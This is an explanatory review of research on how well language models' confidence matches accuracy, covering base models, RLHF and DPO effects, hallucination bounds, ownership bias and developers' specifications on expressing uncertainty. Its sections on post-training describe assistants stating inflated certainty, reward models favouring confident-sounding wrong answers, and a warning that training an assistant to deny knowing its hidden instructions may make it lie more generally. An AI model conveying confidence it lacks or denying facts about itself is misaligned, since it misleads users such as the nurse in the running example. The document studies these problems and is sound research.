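Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, had already proved a general version for models that output probabilities. A model's predictions are close to calibrated if and only if no simple adjustment to them would lower its loss by much. The researchers consider it plausible that well-trained neural networks meet this condition.

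Experiments support the argument for cases where the whole answer is a single token. One example is Kadavath and colleagues' result for lettered options. Another is an OpenAI chart, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, showing that before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the letters A to D were close to how often those letters were correct.

### What a perfect predictor of text reproduces

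The loss depends only on which words come next in the training text, not on whether they are true. Two invented cases show the consequences.

People should lean forward to stop a nosebleed, but many believe they should tilt their head back. Suppose that 70% of the passages on nosebleeds in the training text repeat this misconception and the rest give the correct advice. A perfect predictor of that text would give the misconception a probability of 0.7, and about 70 of every 100 sampled replies would recommend tilting the head back. The model would be perfectly calibrated to the text but have 70% confidence in an answer that is always wrong. More training on the same text would not help, because giving the correct advice a probability above 0.3 would increase the loss.

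In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) created a similar situation on a small scale by training models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In the main experiments with consistent errors, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed a single false rule. Models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 43.5% to 48.8% of the two solutions' combined probability, and larger models with up to 3 billion parameters stayed within one percentage point of 50%. When false solutions outnumbered correct ones four to one, the models gave the false solution the higher probability in 90% of pairs.

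When the errors were random instead, with a different unpredictable mistake in each problem, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, although correct solutions made up only half of the text. This made the model less calibrated to the text but brought it closer to the truth. A model may therefore filter out some scattered mistakes while reproducing a misconception that many writers share. The consistency of the errors does not fully explain the difference, because the correct solution got 55.6% in another experiment with a single false rule. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger.

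In a second invented case, writers who say they are "90% sure" of a claim are right 75% of the time. A model that predicted their text perfectly would use the phrase for the same kinds of claims, so its own "90% sure" claims would also be right 75% of the time. Its stated confidence would be 15 points too high, even though its token probabilities were perfectly calibrated. If writers add "90% sure" to a fifth of such claims, the model gives the phrase a probability of 0.2, which is how often the phrase appears, not the probability that the claim is true.

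The same model could still produce the correct figure in another way. If some of the writers later report how things turned out, and they are typical of the rest, the model would give "right" a probability of 0.75 after the words "I was 90% sure, and it turned out that I was".

In *Are language models good at making predictions?*, the blogger dynomight (2023) asked GPT-4 for probabilities on 5,000 questions from the prediction site Manifold. GPT-4 was overconfident. Events it considered 80% likely happened about 60% to 75% of the time, and events it considered 20% likely happened about 35% to 40% of the time. In the discussion that followed on the forum LessWrong in November 2023, one commenter wrote that base models, unlike chat models, are in some cases perfectly calibrated. dynomight asked whether this was because good calibration on single tokens carries over to the percentages a model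 writes.

A commenter called Sune replied that this would be intuitive for a different procedure, in which one describes a situation, lets the model continue the story many times, and counts how often the event happens. The resulting percentage should be well calibrated as long as the stories in the training text don't favour certain endings. (Crime stories usually end with an arrest, so they would overstate how many burglaries the police solve.) But a written percentage is a token like any other, and a model that imitates text would write calibrated percentages only if the people who wrote the text had done so. Sune thought it very unlikely that they had, and dynomight was persuaded. Another commenter, justinpombrio, added that if people rounded their probabilities to the nearest 10%, a base model would do the same.

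Sune's distinction is correct, and it is why the "90% sure" case goes wrong. Rounding matters less than overconfidence because it moves a figure by at most five points, and errors in the two directions can cancel out. The GPT-4 chart the commenters cited also did not show what they were trying to explain. It showed the model's probabilities for the letters A to D on multiple-choice questions and included no percentages written by the model.

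Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for signs of such imitation in open models with public training data. For each confidence figure a model stated, they retrieved ten training passages that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a probability and the figure. They then estimated how much each passage had influenced the figure by comparing how training on the passage and on the reply would each change the model. For OLMo2-13B, the passages about the subject were more influential in 0.78 comparisons for every one in which the passages about confidence were. For the smaller OLMo2-7B, the ratio was 1.42 to one.

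The first result would be expected if OLMo2-13B had learned more about how people talk about confidence than about when they are right. The second result points the other way. Both are only indirect evidence about base models, because all the models had been post-trained. Xia and colleagues also note that individual influence estimates can be noisy.

### From tokens to meanings

The nurse needs a probability for an answer, and the results so far only cover probabilities for strings of tokens. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that base models are also calibrated at the level of meaning.

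They start with a function B that sorts replies into groups. Given a question x and a reply z, B(x, z) is the group to which the reply belongs. For the question about warfarin, "Vitamin K", "Vit K" and "phytonadione" would go into one group and "Vitamin C" into another. The probability that the model gives to group k is the sum over all the replies in it:

π(k) = sum of p(z | x) over all replies z with B(x, z) = k.

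The model's confidence is π(k*), where k* is the group with the highest probability. In practice, researchers estimate it as the fraction of the model's sampled answers that agree with its most common answer.

Let D be a distribution of questions x paired with reference completions y. The model is B-confidence-calibrated on D if, for every confidence level c,

P(B(x, y) = k*, given that π(k*) = c) = c.

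In other words, among all the questions where the most common answer has 70% of the probability, the reference completion should have the same meaning as that answer 70% of the time. Under this definition, the reference completion y is whatever text the data contain, whether or not it is true.

The central theorem relates this property to the loss. Among all the questions on which the model has confidence c, let a be the share whose reference completion belongs to the most common group. If we multiply the probability of every reply in that group by s and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1, the average loss on these questions changes by ln(1 − c + cs) − a ln s, the same expression as before.

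If the model has 70% confidence but matches the reference only 60% of the time, the best choice is s = 0.64, which lowers the confidence to 60% and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question. If c and a are equal, the slope at s = 1 is zero, and because the expression is convex in ln s, no other value of s does better. A model is therefore calibrated at every confidence level exactly when no reweighting with a separate s for each level would lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues call the absence of any such improvement local loss optimality. They prove that it is equivalent to calibration for any grouping function, and that a model is nearly calibrated if and only if it is nearly loss-optimal.

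The theorem doesn't show that training produces such a model. A language model writes one token at a time, so it can't directly multiply the probability of every reply that means vitamin K. It would have to change the probability of each next token in proportion to

1 − g + gs,

where g is the probability that the reply will end up in the most common group if that token comes next. The model would need a value for c before it writes anything, in order to settle on s, and a value for g at every later token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these values are available, a small circuit added to the model can make the adjustment. Whether training would find that circuit is a separate question.

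Their full argument has three steps, with different support:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no reweighting by confidence would lower its loss | Proved |
| Training leaves no reweighting unused that the model could easily learn | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker result |
| The reweighting is easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing | Conjectured, with a proof that the reweighting is then easy to represent |

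The condition in the last step determines which questions we should expect a model to be calibrated on. The model has to predict how often its own replies will fall into each group, but not which answer is correct. This should be easy when the question is the capital of France, but it is hard for a mathematics problem that takes a page of working, because the model's answer may not be settled until the working is finished. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues expected step-by-step reasoning to break calibration on mathematics, and found that it did.

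### What the experiments on base models found

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the conjecture in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used four sets of open-ended questions: school mathematics (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models (SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five worked examples in the style the model was meant to use, such as a single word or a full sentence.

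Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each question. For mathematics problems with short replies, a program extracted and compared the final answers. For the factual questions, another language model decided which answers had the same meaning. The researchers then checked whether the most common answer was correct, and measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. It made little difference whether they replied with a word or a sentence, as one would expect if the calibration applies to meanings and not to particular wordings. (Many of the post-trained models were overconfident.)

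Model size hardly affected calibration. Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and a base model's accuracy did not correlate with its calibration error. A small model that has learned few facts can be well calibrated if it gives many different answers to a hard question, because the low agreement among those answers matches its low accuracy. A larger model can be right more often and give the same answer more often without being better calibrated.

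Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size in models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. But they measured the probabilities of lettered options, and Nakkiran and colleagues point out that this is a different kind of calibration. A small model can be well calibrated when it answers in its own words even if it is poorly calibrated when it chooses between letters.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition about predicting one's own answers. They gave each of five Qwen2.5 base models a small add-on and trained it to predict the model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. They did this on GSM8K for three styles of reply, giving 15 combinations. Where the add-on came close to the model's actual distribution, the original model was well calibrated. The add-on did badly with step-by-step reasoning and with the smallest model answering in full sentences,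 and calibration errors were also larger in these cases. The method needs no answer key, so a developer could use it to predict where a model will be miscalibrated, but the evidence for this is limited to 15 combinations from one model family and one set of questions.

Image classifiers also learn by minimising log loss, but some are badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on unseen text and stop before it starts to rise. Image classifiers are often trained past that point, because their developers care about accuracy. Training on log loss therefore tends to improve calibration on new cases only while it is still reducing the loss on them.

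These experiments measure confidence in the most common of 50 answers, and a nurse who asks only once may receive a different one. They also measure that confidence by agreement between samples, so they don't show that a base model would write accurate percentages. Nakkiran and colleagues leave that question open.

### When matching the text means being right

The theorem concerns agreement with the completions in the data, but the experiments measured correctness. The two coincide here because the completions in these datasets are answer keys. When the key for a trivia question is "Paris" and the model's most common answer means Paris, the model has both matched the data and answered correctly. Calibration to text is therefore also calibration to truth when the completions are true and the questions with their completions resemble the model's training text.

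In the nosebleed case, the test data can't both resemble the training text and be true. If the test passages are drawn from the training text, 70% of them are false. If the completions come from a correct answer key, they no longer resemble the text, because the correct answer is always to lean forward and most of the writers say the opposite. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as a dataset where they would expect different behaviour for this reason.

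Kadavath and colleagues, however, found their models well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the questions had lettered options. This is consistent with the theory, because a question's format also affects which text it resembles. A question with lettered options and the word "Answer:" looks like an exam, and published exams usually come with correct answer keys. The same question written like a casual forum post resembles text in which people repeat what they have heard. If 70% of forum posts but only 5% of first-aid manuals recommend tilting the head back, a good predictor of text would give that advice a probability near 0.7 after the forum-style prompt and near 0.05 after one that resembles a manual. Each figure would be calibrated to the text its prompt resembles. This standard therefore has its own reference class problem, since whoever writes the prompt helps to choose which text counts.

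Strictly, the theory predicts calibration only on the distribution the model learned from, and nobody trains a base model on GSM8K alone. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training text is so large and varied that a model behaves as though it had learned from each test set. They also sketch a more careful version that treats the training text as a mixture of separate sources. In this version, a model should be calibrated on each source if it can easily predict its own answers and easily tell which source a question comes from. Trivia is easy to tell from school mathematics, but a question about an ordinary drug pair may look almost the same as one about a pair with an unusual risk. In that case, the theory gives no reason to expect calibration on each kind separately.

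Even a source that contains only true statements can be misleading. Medical writers have more reason to publish the drug interactions they find than to list harmless pairs, so the share of passages that report an interaction is probably higher than the share of drug pairs that interact. A base model could match the share of passages exactly and still be badly wrong about how many drug pairs interact.

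### Why a calibrated base model states some falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a calibrated model must produce falsehoods at a certain rate even if every statement in its training text is true. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which one can't work out from other facts, such as that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday.

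"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" calls a model calibrated if the statements it generates with probability z each make up, on average, a share z of the statements in natural text. Its argument starts from the Good–Turing estimate, by which the share of items that appear exactly once in a large sample is close to the probability that the next item will be new. Suppose the training text includes reports of what people ate for lunch. If half of these reports appear only once, about half of all future lunch reports will be ones the model has never seen, and a calibrated model has to leave roughly this much probability for unseen reports. But nothing in the training text shows which unseen reports are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

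In its simplest form, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99% over training texts of n documents:

falsehood rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

If a perfectly calibrated model is trained on a million documents, half the facts are seen once, and every fact has a million possible falsehoods, the right-hand side is 0.5 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 0.49, so nearly half of the model's lunch reports would be false.

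The proof makes several assumptions:

- The model writes without a prompt.
- Each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, and the training text contains no errors.
- The documents are independent samples from a world that does not change.
- There are far more possible falsehoods than facts.
- Given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. (Kalai and Vempala also prove a version that allows limited differences.)

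Most of these assumptions make the setting easier for the model than real use, so the true rate could well be higher. The last one is more restrictive. For example, a patient's previous meals help predict the next one, and a model that learns such patterns can do better than the bound suggests.

The bound does not apply to facts that the training text repeats many times, or to systematic facts such as sums. Base models make mistakes about these too, but Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why calibration should require those mistakes. They give the example of references to published articles, which usually appear in several places, so an invented reference is more likely to have another cause, such as the model's limited capacity. By the same reasoning, the bound gives the nurse little reason to expect mistakes about the best-known drug interactions, and more reason to expect them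 about a remark that appears in a single case report.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that receive prompts and can reply "I don't know". In their example, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They emphasise that falsehoods are inevitable only for base models. A system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else would make no errors, but it would predict text poorly and would not be calibrated in their sense.

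*Hallucination* is a slightly misleading word for the errors these theorems describe. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the framework of Kalai and Vempala does not define truth independently of the text. A statement is a fact if it can occur in the source of the training text, and a falsehood otherwise. If that source includes people who recommend tilting the head back for a nosebleed, the advice counts as a fact. The theorems therefore describe the errors a model adds to those it copies from its source.

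Das and Srivastava also show that a model can't avoid these errors by giving up calibration if it still produces statements that are absent from its training text. Under nearly the same assumptions, they prove that, with high probability, most of the weight any model gives to such statements falls on falsehoods. The errors therefore depend on how much the model generates beyond its training text, and calibration leads to errors because it forces the model to produce new statements.

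In simulations with simple models, Miao and Kearns (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025) found that the rate of falsehoods rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once, as expected. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved the rate of falsehoods.

None of this makes calibration harmful in itself. Suppose a base model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. It is perfectly calibrated, because a date chosen this way is right once in 365 times. But if the model has to write a date, it will almost certainly write a false one, and the sentence will look the same as one about a birthday it has seen a thousand times. The reader would need to see the 1/365 to tell them apart, and a single reply does not contain it.

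## How post-training and the assistant role change confidence

A base model completing a forum thread in which a nurse asks about two drugs might write a stranger's reply: "I'm 80% sure they don't interact." The model is predicting what the stranger wrote, and the prediction is good if strangers in such threads often write that, whether or not the drugs interact. When an assistant gives the nurse the same sentence, it is making a claim to the nurse, who will expect about 80% of such claims to be right.

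Post-training changes the probabilities that the network gives to the next token, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the network learns to predict example replies written by people or by other models. In preference training, developers adjust the network to make the kinds of replies people prefer more probable. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second network, the reward model, scores the replies. Developers can carry out both stages without checking whether claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

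### Whose confidence the number expresses

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that a network learns to simulate many kinds of people and characters as it learns to predict the text they appear in. On this view, post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. The network is like an author, and the Assistant is like someone in the author's story. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, credit the idea to several earlier writers.

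The blogger nostalgebraist's essay "the void" stresses how little the assistant character had to start from. Jan summarises the argument in *Jan's Shortform*: the original training text contained no helpful AI assistants, so a network asked to play one had to invent most of the part. The character became more detailed only later, as text about real assistants entered the training data of new models. A description like "helpful assistant" doesn't specify how sure the character should sound about drug interactions.

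Marks and colleagues ask what we should conclude when a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or the author may believe it too. The line may also serve some purpose other than portraying the character. A stated confidence raises similar questions. Suppose the assistant tells the nurse it is 95% sure that two drugs don't interact, but only 60 of 100 repeated replies agree. The 95% could be:

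- the character's confidence, if the network portrays an expert who would be 95% sure, although the network's own information supports much less;
- the network's estimate, if it has worked out a chance of being right and got it wrong;
- an imitation of how such characters talk, if people who answer these questions tend to write "95%" and the figure doesn't come from any estimate.

How to fix a poorly calibrated confidence figure depends on what produces it. If it reflects an overconfident character, developers could train a more modest one. If it is a bad estimate, they should train the model on how often its answers are right. If it is only a habit of speech, the nurse should ignore it until training has connected it to accuracy.

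There is good evidence that networks represent the Assistant as one character among many. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in the internal activity of several models that separates the Assistant from other characters. The Assistant lies at one end, close to helpful human professionals, and the same direction already exists in the base models. But Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the persona view explains an assistant's behaviour, and some of their own examples don't fit it well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, but began its reply by calling it incorrect and then reversed itself. Their best guess is that the network had learned both a habit of answering "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and a good knowledge of arithmetic, but failed to combine them into one believable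 character.

The persona view also implies that training an assistant to sound a certain way is risky. Marks and colleagues argue that each training example makes the Assistant more like a character who would give the reply in that example. They warn that an assistant trained to deny knowing its hidden instructions, when it could decline to reveal them, may become more willing to lie in general. By the same reasoning, rewarding "I'm certain" on questions where the network has little basis for an answer could produce a character that bluffs.

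### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report contains the best-known evidence that post-training can worsen calibration. On a subset of MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after.

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that their own models were poorly calibrated after RLHF, and that temperature scaling largely corrected this. They used a temperature of 2.5, which would turn two options at 95% and 5% into about 76% and 24%. Since adjusting one number corrected most of the miscalibration, RLHF seems to have mostly made the probabilities too extreme and left much of the information in them intact.

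Post-training can also make a model's replies less informative about whether it is right. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 12 replies to each question and used the spread of meanings among them to predict whether the model was right. The AUROC fell from 0.875 for the base model to 0.792 for the chat model on trivia, and from 0.778 to 0.681 on a second set of factual questions. Agreement among replies was a weaker sign of correctness for the chat model, and assigning a lower confidence to each level of agreement would not change that.

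Part of the loss came from the chat model's sensitivity to wording. When Cox and colleagues spread the 12 samples over six paraphrases of each question, the chat model's AUROC rose to 0.836 and 0.731, recovering about half of the difference, while the base model's barely changed. The chat model could give much the same answer every time to one phrasing and a different answer to another. To find out how settled an assistant's answer is, a hospital would therefore learn more by rephrasing a nurse's question than by repeating it. However, this result comes from a single pair of small, fairly old models, and the two versions did not get the same questions right, which can also affect AUROC.

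### Why rewards favour extreme probabilities

Nakkiran and colleagues looked for the stage of post-training that harms calibration. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred to the other. The base and supervised models were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO model was badly miscalibrated.

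This fits their theorem linking calibration to log loss, because supervised fine-tuning still minimises log loss and DPO does not. The difference is easy to see in a simple case. Take a large group of drug questions that the network can't tell apart, where "no interaction" is correct 70% of the time. Log loss is lowest when the network gives "no interaction" a probability of 0.7. Now suppose training gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If the network answers "no interaction" with probability q, its average reward is

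0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest at q = 1. The reward favours giving the likelier answer every time.

In practice, RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's expected reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. The rewards for the two answers differ by 0.4 on average, so with β = 0.1 the odds in favour of "no interaction" grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and its probability rises from 70% to 99%. This makes the assistant more useful, because a single sampled reply is now right about 70% of the time, up from 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). But agreement among samples no longer matches accuracy, since 99% of replies now give an answer that is right only about 70% of the time.

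Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense describe a related account by Xiao and colleagues (2025), who blame "preference collapse". In this account, training for human preference leads the model to neglect other answers that may be correct, so its probability concentrates on one.

Preference training can't be the whole explanation. According to the same review of earlier work, Zhu and colleagues found in 2023 that instruction tuning and synthetic training data were the main causes of miscalibration. Supervised fine-tuning uses a loss that rewards calibration, but only to the example replies. If experts wrote those replies and were nearly always sure, a model can match their text well while sounding surer than its own knowledge justifies. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect calibration to survive preference training, but they don't claim that preference training must break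 it.

### Underconfidence after step-by-step reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning breaks calibration on mathematics because a model can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. This makes base models underconfident, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that the underconfidence is systematic.

Suppose a base model works through a school arithmetic problem 50 times, reaching the right answer in 30 attempts and various wrong answers in the other 20. If every problem in the test goes this way, the most common answer is always right, but the model's confidence in it, measured as the share of samples that agree, is only 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues report this pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the most common answer was almost always right but often led by a modest margin.

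After post-training, models that reasoned step by step were still underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder competition problems, so whether a model is underconfident or overconfident depends on the questions as well as the training.

Whether the 60% is an error depends on which answer it refers to. A researcher who collects 50 solutions and takes the most common answer should be almost certain of it. A nurse who asks once for a dose calculation gets just one of those solutions, which is right 60% of the time. In this example, the level of agreement is perfectly calibrated as confidence in a single reply but far too low for the majority answer.

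### The same answer from the assistant and from the user

Post-training usually introduces a chat format, in which special markers divide a conversation into the user's turns and the assistant's. Earlier studies had tested post-trained models only in this format, so they couldn't show whether the training or the format was to blame. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two. They took six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and tested each on MMLU in three ways. They used the probabilities of all four answer letters, including the three wrong ones, as confidence scores. The averages over the six models were:

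| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Post-trained model, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Post-trained model, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

On average, post-training added 0.131 to the ECE and the chat format added only another 0.027, but the increases varied widely between models. With the plain prompt, post-training raised the ECE of the largest Llama model from 0.057 to 0.080, and that of the smallest Gemma model from 0.062 to 0.384. In each family, ECE rose less for the larger model. Post-training doesn't have to harm calibration this much, though the comparison can't show which part of each developer's training method made the difference.

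Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models for their confidence in each of the four options, using P(True), a percentage or a phrase from "very low" to "very high". Post-trained models again did worse than base models. But the base models' percentages were poor too, with an average ECE of 0.39, compared with 0.61 for post-trained models in the chat format. This bears on a question that Nakkiran and colleagues left open, whether base models that are calibrated in their answers also write accurate percentages. These six did not. (Because only one option in four is correct, a model that stated 86% for every option would also have an ECE of 0.61.)

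Their most revealing experiment changed only who appeared to give the answer. In one version, the assistant's turn contained the answer and the user then asked how confident the assistant was. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the answer. The models were more confident when the answer stood in the assistant's turn, by the following average numbers of percentage points:

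| | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, MMLU | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| Six open models, MMLU without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| Six open models, school mathematics | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Six open models, common misconceptions | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. They had reason to expect the opposite, since assistants are known for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. The effect varied in size. For the largest Llama model on MMLU, the difference was 11 points for P(True) but less than 3 for percentages and phrases.

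Here, a model's "own" answer means one placed in the assistant's turn. In the main MMLU test, the researchers placed each of the four options there, so the models would not have chosen most of the answers they treated as their own. The answer's position in the conversation raised the models' confidence, whether or not they had produced the answer. The wording of the percentage prompt may also have contributed, because one version used "your answer" and the other used "the answer".

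The network and the answer were the same in both versions, so the stated confidence should not have changed if it reported only the network's information about the answer. Part of it therefore seems to reflect the assistant role. Reading token probabilities doesn't avoid this problem, since P(True) is a token probability and it also rose by 16 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend using the bias to reduce overconfidence by letting the assistant answer, then presenting its answer as the user's and asking for a confidence. On MMLU this lowered the ECE by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the method. The test somewhat overstates the benefit, because three of every four answers were wrong and almost any reduction in confidence would have helped. The improvement was smaller on the tasks without answer options, at 0.06 to 0.18. The models' confidence also generally failed to separate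 right answers from wrong ones clearly, whether the answer was presented as the assistant's or the user's. A hospital could use this technique to get less inflated figures, but it should not assume that they would better help the pharmacist decide which answers to check.

### Confident graders and guesses treated as evidence

Rewards for correct answers explain why an assistant keeps giving the same answer, but not why it says it is sure. To explain the stated certainty, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often score confident replies higher whether or not they are correct.

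Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose that before RLHF an assistant sounds certain in 20% of its replies and hedges in the rest, and that the reward model scores certain-sounding replies 0.3 higher on average. With the same penalty as before, β = 0.1, the odds of sounding certain grow by a factor of e³, or about 20, and the share of certain-sounding replies rises to 83%. Because the bonus doesn't depend on correctness, wrong answers gain as much certainty as right ones.

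nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in the post *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*. Imagine reading a document by a physics professor who calls a certain method the state of the art in a field you have never heard of. You would reasonably conclude that the method probably is the state of the art, and that the professor won't take it back two paragraphs later. A network in training constantly meets such documents. Someone else wrote them, so each sentence can contain information that the network lacks, and it learns to use what it has just read to predict what follows.

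When the network generates a reply, this habit misfires, because the text it has just read is its own. Suppose it gives "no interaction" a probability of 60%. If a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time wrote "there is no interaction", the probability should rise to

0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.97.

If the network produced the same words by sampling from its own 60% probability, they add no evidence about the drugs, and the probability should stay at 60%. A network that treats its own words as the pharmacist's will continue writing as though the probability were 97%.

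nostalgebraist argues that post-training makes this worse by casting the Assistant as an ideal expert on whatever the user asks about, which is exactly the kind of author whose statements deserve belief. Such an expert has little occasion to write "I was wrong" or "I'm confused". The ownership bias is what one would expect if networks trust the Assistant's statements more than the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues explain it in much the same way: the model behaves as though it would not have given an answer without being confident in it. But neither explanation has had a direct test, and a network could also have learned from its training conversations that answers in the assistant's turn are usually correct, without mistaking anything for outside evidence.

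The post also gives a practical reason why supervised examples rarely fix the problem. An annotator needs to know only the truth to write a good expert answer, but to write "I don't know" in the right places, they must also find out which questions this particular network can answer correctly. nostalgebraist thinks this is harder but feasible, for example with a second round of training that encourages caution wherever the model's first answers were wrong or inconsistent. Not every model refuses to back down, either. A commenter pointed to a published example in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 begins to state a mathematical fact, notices that it hasn't established it, and then works it out.

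### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their assistants should behave, including how they should express uncertainty. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, treats calibration as part of honesty. Claude should hold calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, admit when it doesn't know something, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

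Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the claims are right, and faithful if it matches the model's own uncertainty. An assistant that gives the same answer in 95 of 100 replies and says "95% sure" may be perfectly faithful, even if such answers are right only 70% of the time. The persona view complicates faithfulness, because the confidence Claude "has" could mean the character's or the network's, and the two may differ.

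The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of an assistant's errors, along with giving users what they need to make their own informed decisions (OpenAI, 2025). The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that an earlier version classed "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the kind of default that developers and users can most easily override. That version also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

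The ranking doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another, and that determines when an assistant should hedge. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. An assistant with a chance p of being right should then answer confidently when p is above 50% and stay silent when it is below, and it never gains by hedging. If a confident wrong answer scores -4 instead of 0, hedging is the best choice for any p between 50% and 83%. Both sets of values fit the ranking, but most nurses asking about a deadly drug interaction would want the assistant to use the second.

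OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in August 2026 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution's ideals, and OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target for its models' behaviour.

None of these passages specifies the set of cases that an assistant's confidence should be calibrated against. Anthropic's wording refers to correctness in general and to the model's own confidence, while OpenAI's refers to users' decisions. If Claude's "80% sure" were right 80% of the time on exam questions but 60% of the time in an intensive care unit, the constitution would not be enough to determine whether Claude had met its standard. Checking whether an assistant conveys the confidence it has also requires a way to find out what that confidence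 is.

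## Calibration to the model's own answers when asked again

Anthropic asks Claude to convey the confidence it has. A simple way to find out how settled a model is on an answer is to ask it again. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose that an assistant's stated confidence should reflect how consistently it would give the same answer, a target they call faithful uncertainty. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. By this standard, the "80% sure" given to the nurse is accurate if the model would deny an interaction in about 80 of 100 replies to her question, whether or not the two drugs interact.

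### How researchers score faithfulness

A reply often makes several claims, some more firmly than others, so the score compares wording and confidence claim by claim. For a reply with N assertions A₁ to A_N,

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × sum of |dec(Aₙ) − conf(Aₙ)|.

The first term, decisiveness, is the probability that a reader would give the assertion, judging only by how the reply words it. The second is the model's own confidence, estimated from K further replies to the same question:

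conf(A) = 1 − (number of the K replies that contradict A) / K.

A score of 1 means that the wording of every assertion matches the model's confidence in it. Counting contradictions, unlike counting matches, also works for questions with many right answers, because a model can name a different drug each time without contradicting its earlier replies.

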